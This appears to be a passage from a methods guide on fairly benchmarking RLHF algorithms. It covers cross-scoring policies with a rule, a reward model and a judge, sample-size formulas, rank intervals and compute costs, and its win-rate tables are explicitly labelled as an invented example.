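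### Choosing two rewards and a judge

A learned reward is safest when it is built from the same model family as the policy and trained on similar prompts. A designer can label a few hundred pairs of the SFT model's answers and reject any reward model that ranks them little better than chance.

The designer should fuzz-test a rule-based reward before training and publish its formula, including any length penalty. Partial credit also needs care. Shang and colleagues trained a Qwen model to meet two constraints at once, with a reward of 0.5 for each. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the policy sometimes learned only that one. Rewarding only answers that met both constraints could teach the policy both, but in one set-up this worked in only about half of the runs.

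The judge should come from a different model family from the policy and the reward model, because Malik and colleagues found that reward models tend to favour text from the model they were built on.

### Scoring every policy three ways

The central step is to train every algorithm on both rewards, then score every finished policy with the rule, the reward model and the judge. Each figure in this invented example is a win rate against the SFT model on the same prompts.

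| Training reward | Algorithm | Scored by the rule | Scored by the reward model | Scored by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | A | 82% | 52% | 54% |
| Rule | B | 74% | 58% | 61% |
| Reward model | A | 56% | 80% | 67% |
| Reward model | B | 58% | 72% | 62% |

If the benchmark scored each policy with its own training reward, A would win twice, by 8 points each time. The judge puts B ahead by 7 points after training on the rule, and A ahead by 5 after training on the reward model. Two subtractions separate general quality from fit:

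A's average lead = (−7 + 5) / 2 = −1

change in A's lead = 5 − (−7) = 12

With 1,000 prompts and no other source of random variation, the margins of error are about ±3 and ±6 points. The results show no sign that either algorithm is better in general, but they are good evidence that A suits the reward model and B suits the rule. If the rule-trained A had scored 66 per cent with the judge, A would have led by 5 points under both rewards, and it would be fair to conclude that A is the better algorithm.

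The other columns help to check the judge. For the rule-trained policies, the reward model and the judge both rank B ahead, and neither was used in that training. For the policies trained with the reward model, B is slightly ahead under the rule, but A is ahead under the judge. Perhaps the rule misses a real improvement, or the judge and the reward model are both biased towards long answers. Human raters should compare a sample of those answers.

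### Tuning, distance and seeds

Each algorithm needs the same number of tuning runs under each reward. Otherwise, the change in algorithm A's lead could come from settings that suited only one reward. Shang and colleagues standardise the rewards in each batch to put their reward models on a common scale, which removes one source of unfairness but does not replace tuning.

Designers should select the best run on one set of prompts and report its score on another. If 27 equally good runs had independent errors on 200 prompts, the highest-scoring one would look about 7 points better than it was.

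A lead can also come from moving further from the SFT model. Suppose A reached its 67 per cent at a KL divergence of 30, while B stopped at 12 with 62 per cent, the same score as A's checkpoint at 12. Training B for longer might then have closed the gap. Plotting the judge's score against KL divergence for saved checkpoints would show this. The benchmark should still report each algorithm's best point, because Gao and colleagues found that PPO needs much more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement. Comparing scores at equal KL divergence is fairer for similar methods, such as PPO and GRPO.

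Repeated runs are essential as well. Huang and colleagues used four seeds for each model size.

### Separating 60 from 65 per cent

Miller gives a formula for the number of prompts needed to detect a gap δ between two models. With 5 per cent significance, 80 per cent power and one answer per prompt, it becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · V / δ²

where V is the variance of the difference between the two models' results on a prompt. For independent win rates of 60 and 65 per cent, V = 0.6 · 0.4 + 0.65 · 0.35 = 0.4675, and δ is 0.05.

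| Assumptions | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| Independent results | 1,470 |
| Same prompts, results correlated at 0.5 | 730 |
| Independent, corrected for all 153 pairs of 18 algorithms | 3,700 |
| Independent, judge wrong at random 20% of the time | 4,300 |

The last row is high because such a judge would report true win rates of 60 and 65 per cent as 56 and 59, narrowing the gap from five points to three. Even if the judge made no errors and the results were independent, the better algorithm would score higher only about 85 per cent of the time on the 200 prompts that Spangher and colleagues used, and the gap would be statistically significant less than one time in five.

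These figures leave out variation between seeds. If results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, one run per algorithm is not enough, however many prompts the benchmark has. Each algorithm needs at least three runs, and even with five runs each and results correlated at 0.5, the benchmark still needs up to about 1,470 prompts.

When two algorithms are close, comparing their answers directly uses human judges more efficiently than comparing each with the SFT model. If the algorithms beat the SFT model 65 and 60 per cent of the time, the first should beat the second 55 per cent of the time under the Bradley–Terry model. About 700 direct comparisons would detect that difference.

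Human raters should also check the judge on each algorithm's answers separately. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a check on one model may not hold for another, and that a small remaining bias can reverse the order of two nearly tied models. If the raters and the judge disagree on a quarter of 200 prompts, the estimate of the judge's bias on that algorithm's answers has a margin of error of ±7 points. This is precise enough to detect a serious bias, but not to show whether a 5-point gap between algorithms is real.

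### Reporting ranks as ranges

A table of scores with error bars leaves readers to work out which places in the ranking are secure. The table below reports this directly, using Frick and colleagues' ratings. The order of two policies counts as undecided if their 95 per cent intervals overlap, and the last column gives every place each policy could hold. These policies differ in their reward model, not their algorithm, but the same method applies to ranking algorithms.

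| Reward model used for training | Rating | 95% interval | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 1216 | 1206–1226 | 1–4 |
| Athene 8B | 1209 | 1199–1219 | 1–4 |
| InternLM2 7B | 1204 | 1194–1212 | 1–5 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 1200 | 1191–1209 | 1–5 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 1189 | 1181–1198 | 3–8 |
| Skywork 8B | 1176 | 1166–1185 | 5–9 |
| Skywork 27B | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 5–9 |
| InternLM2 20B | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 5–9 |
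| Nemotron 340B | 1172 | 1163–1180 | 6–9 |

After more than 12,000 votes, four policies could still rank first. The overlap rule is slightly too conservative, since two policies' intervals can overlap even when the difference between them is statistically significant.

Resampling gives better ranges for the ranks. A program draws prompts at random with replacement, keeping all the algorithms' answers to each prompt together. It also resamples each algorithm's seeds, then ranks the algorithms again. After 1,000 repeats, an algorithm's range is the middle 95 per cent of its ranks. The share of repeats in which it came first is also worth reporting. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly resamples whole questions, because different versions of one question are not independent. Uncertain ranks are common on leaderboards, and when *evalci*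 (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of models, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### What it costs, and when one reward is enough

Training takes most of the compute. Testing five algorithms with two rewards, using 27 settings for each pair and four extra seeds of the best setting, takes 5 · 2 · (27 + 4) = 310 runs. Li's runs, on school mathematics with an exact-match score, averaged about one GPU-hour, so 310 of them would take about 300 GPU-hours. At the average for Spangher and colleagues' benchmark, 310 runs would take about 2,700 TPU-hours. Each of Malik and colleagues' PPO runs used 16 GPUs for two days, so 310 of them would take about 238,000 GPU-hours.

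Training on a second reward doubles the training compute, while scoring the finished policies with a third scorer adds little. Designers can save more compute by dropping clearly weak algorithms after a coarse sweep than by leaving out the second reward. If they have enough compute for only one reward, they should name it in the headline result, as in "best of five algorithms when trained on ROUGE".

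Debugging an algorithm doesn't require a learned reward or a judge. The aim is to check whether the code raises the reward it receives, so exploiting the reward counts as success. A rule that is quick to compute works better because it gives the same answer the same score every time, and the correct result of training may be known in advance. Suppose that a model can give only two answers, initially gives each half the time, and earns 1 for the first and 0 for the second. With a KL weight of 0.5, the best policy multiplies the odds of the first answer by exp(1/0.5), or 7.4, and gives it 88 per cent of the time. If a REINFORCE program settles at 98 per cent instead, its KL penalty is probably half as strong as intended. With a learned reward and a judge, the same bug could look like ordinary overoptimisation.
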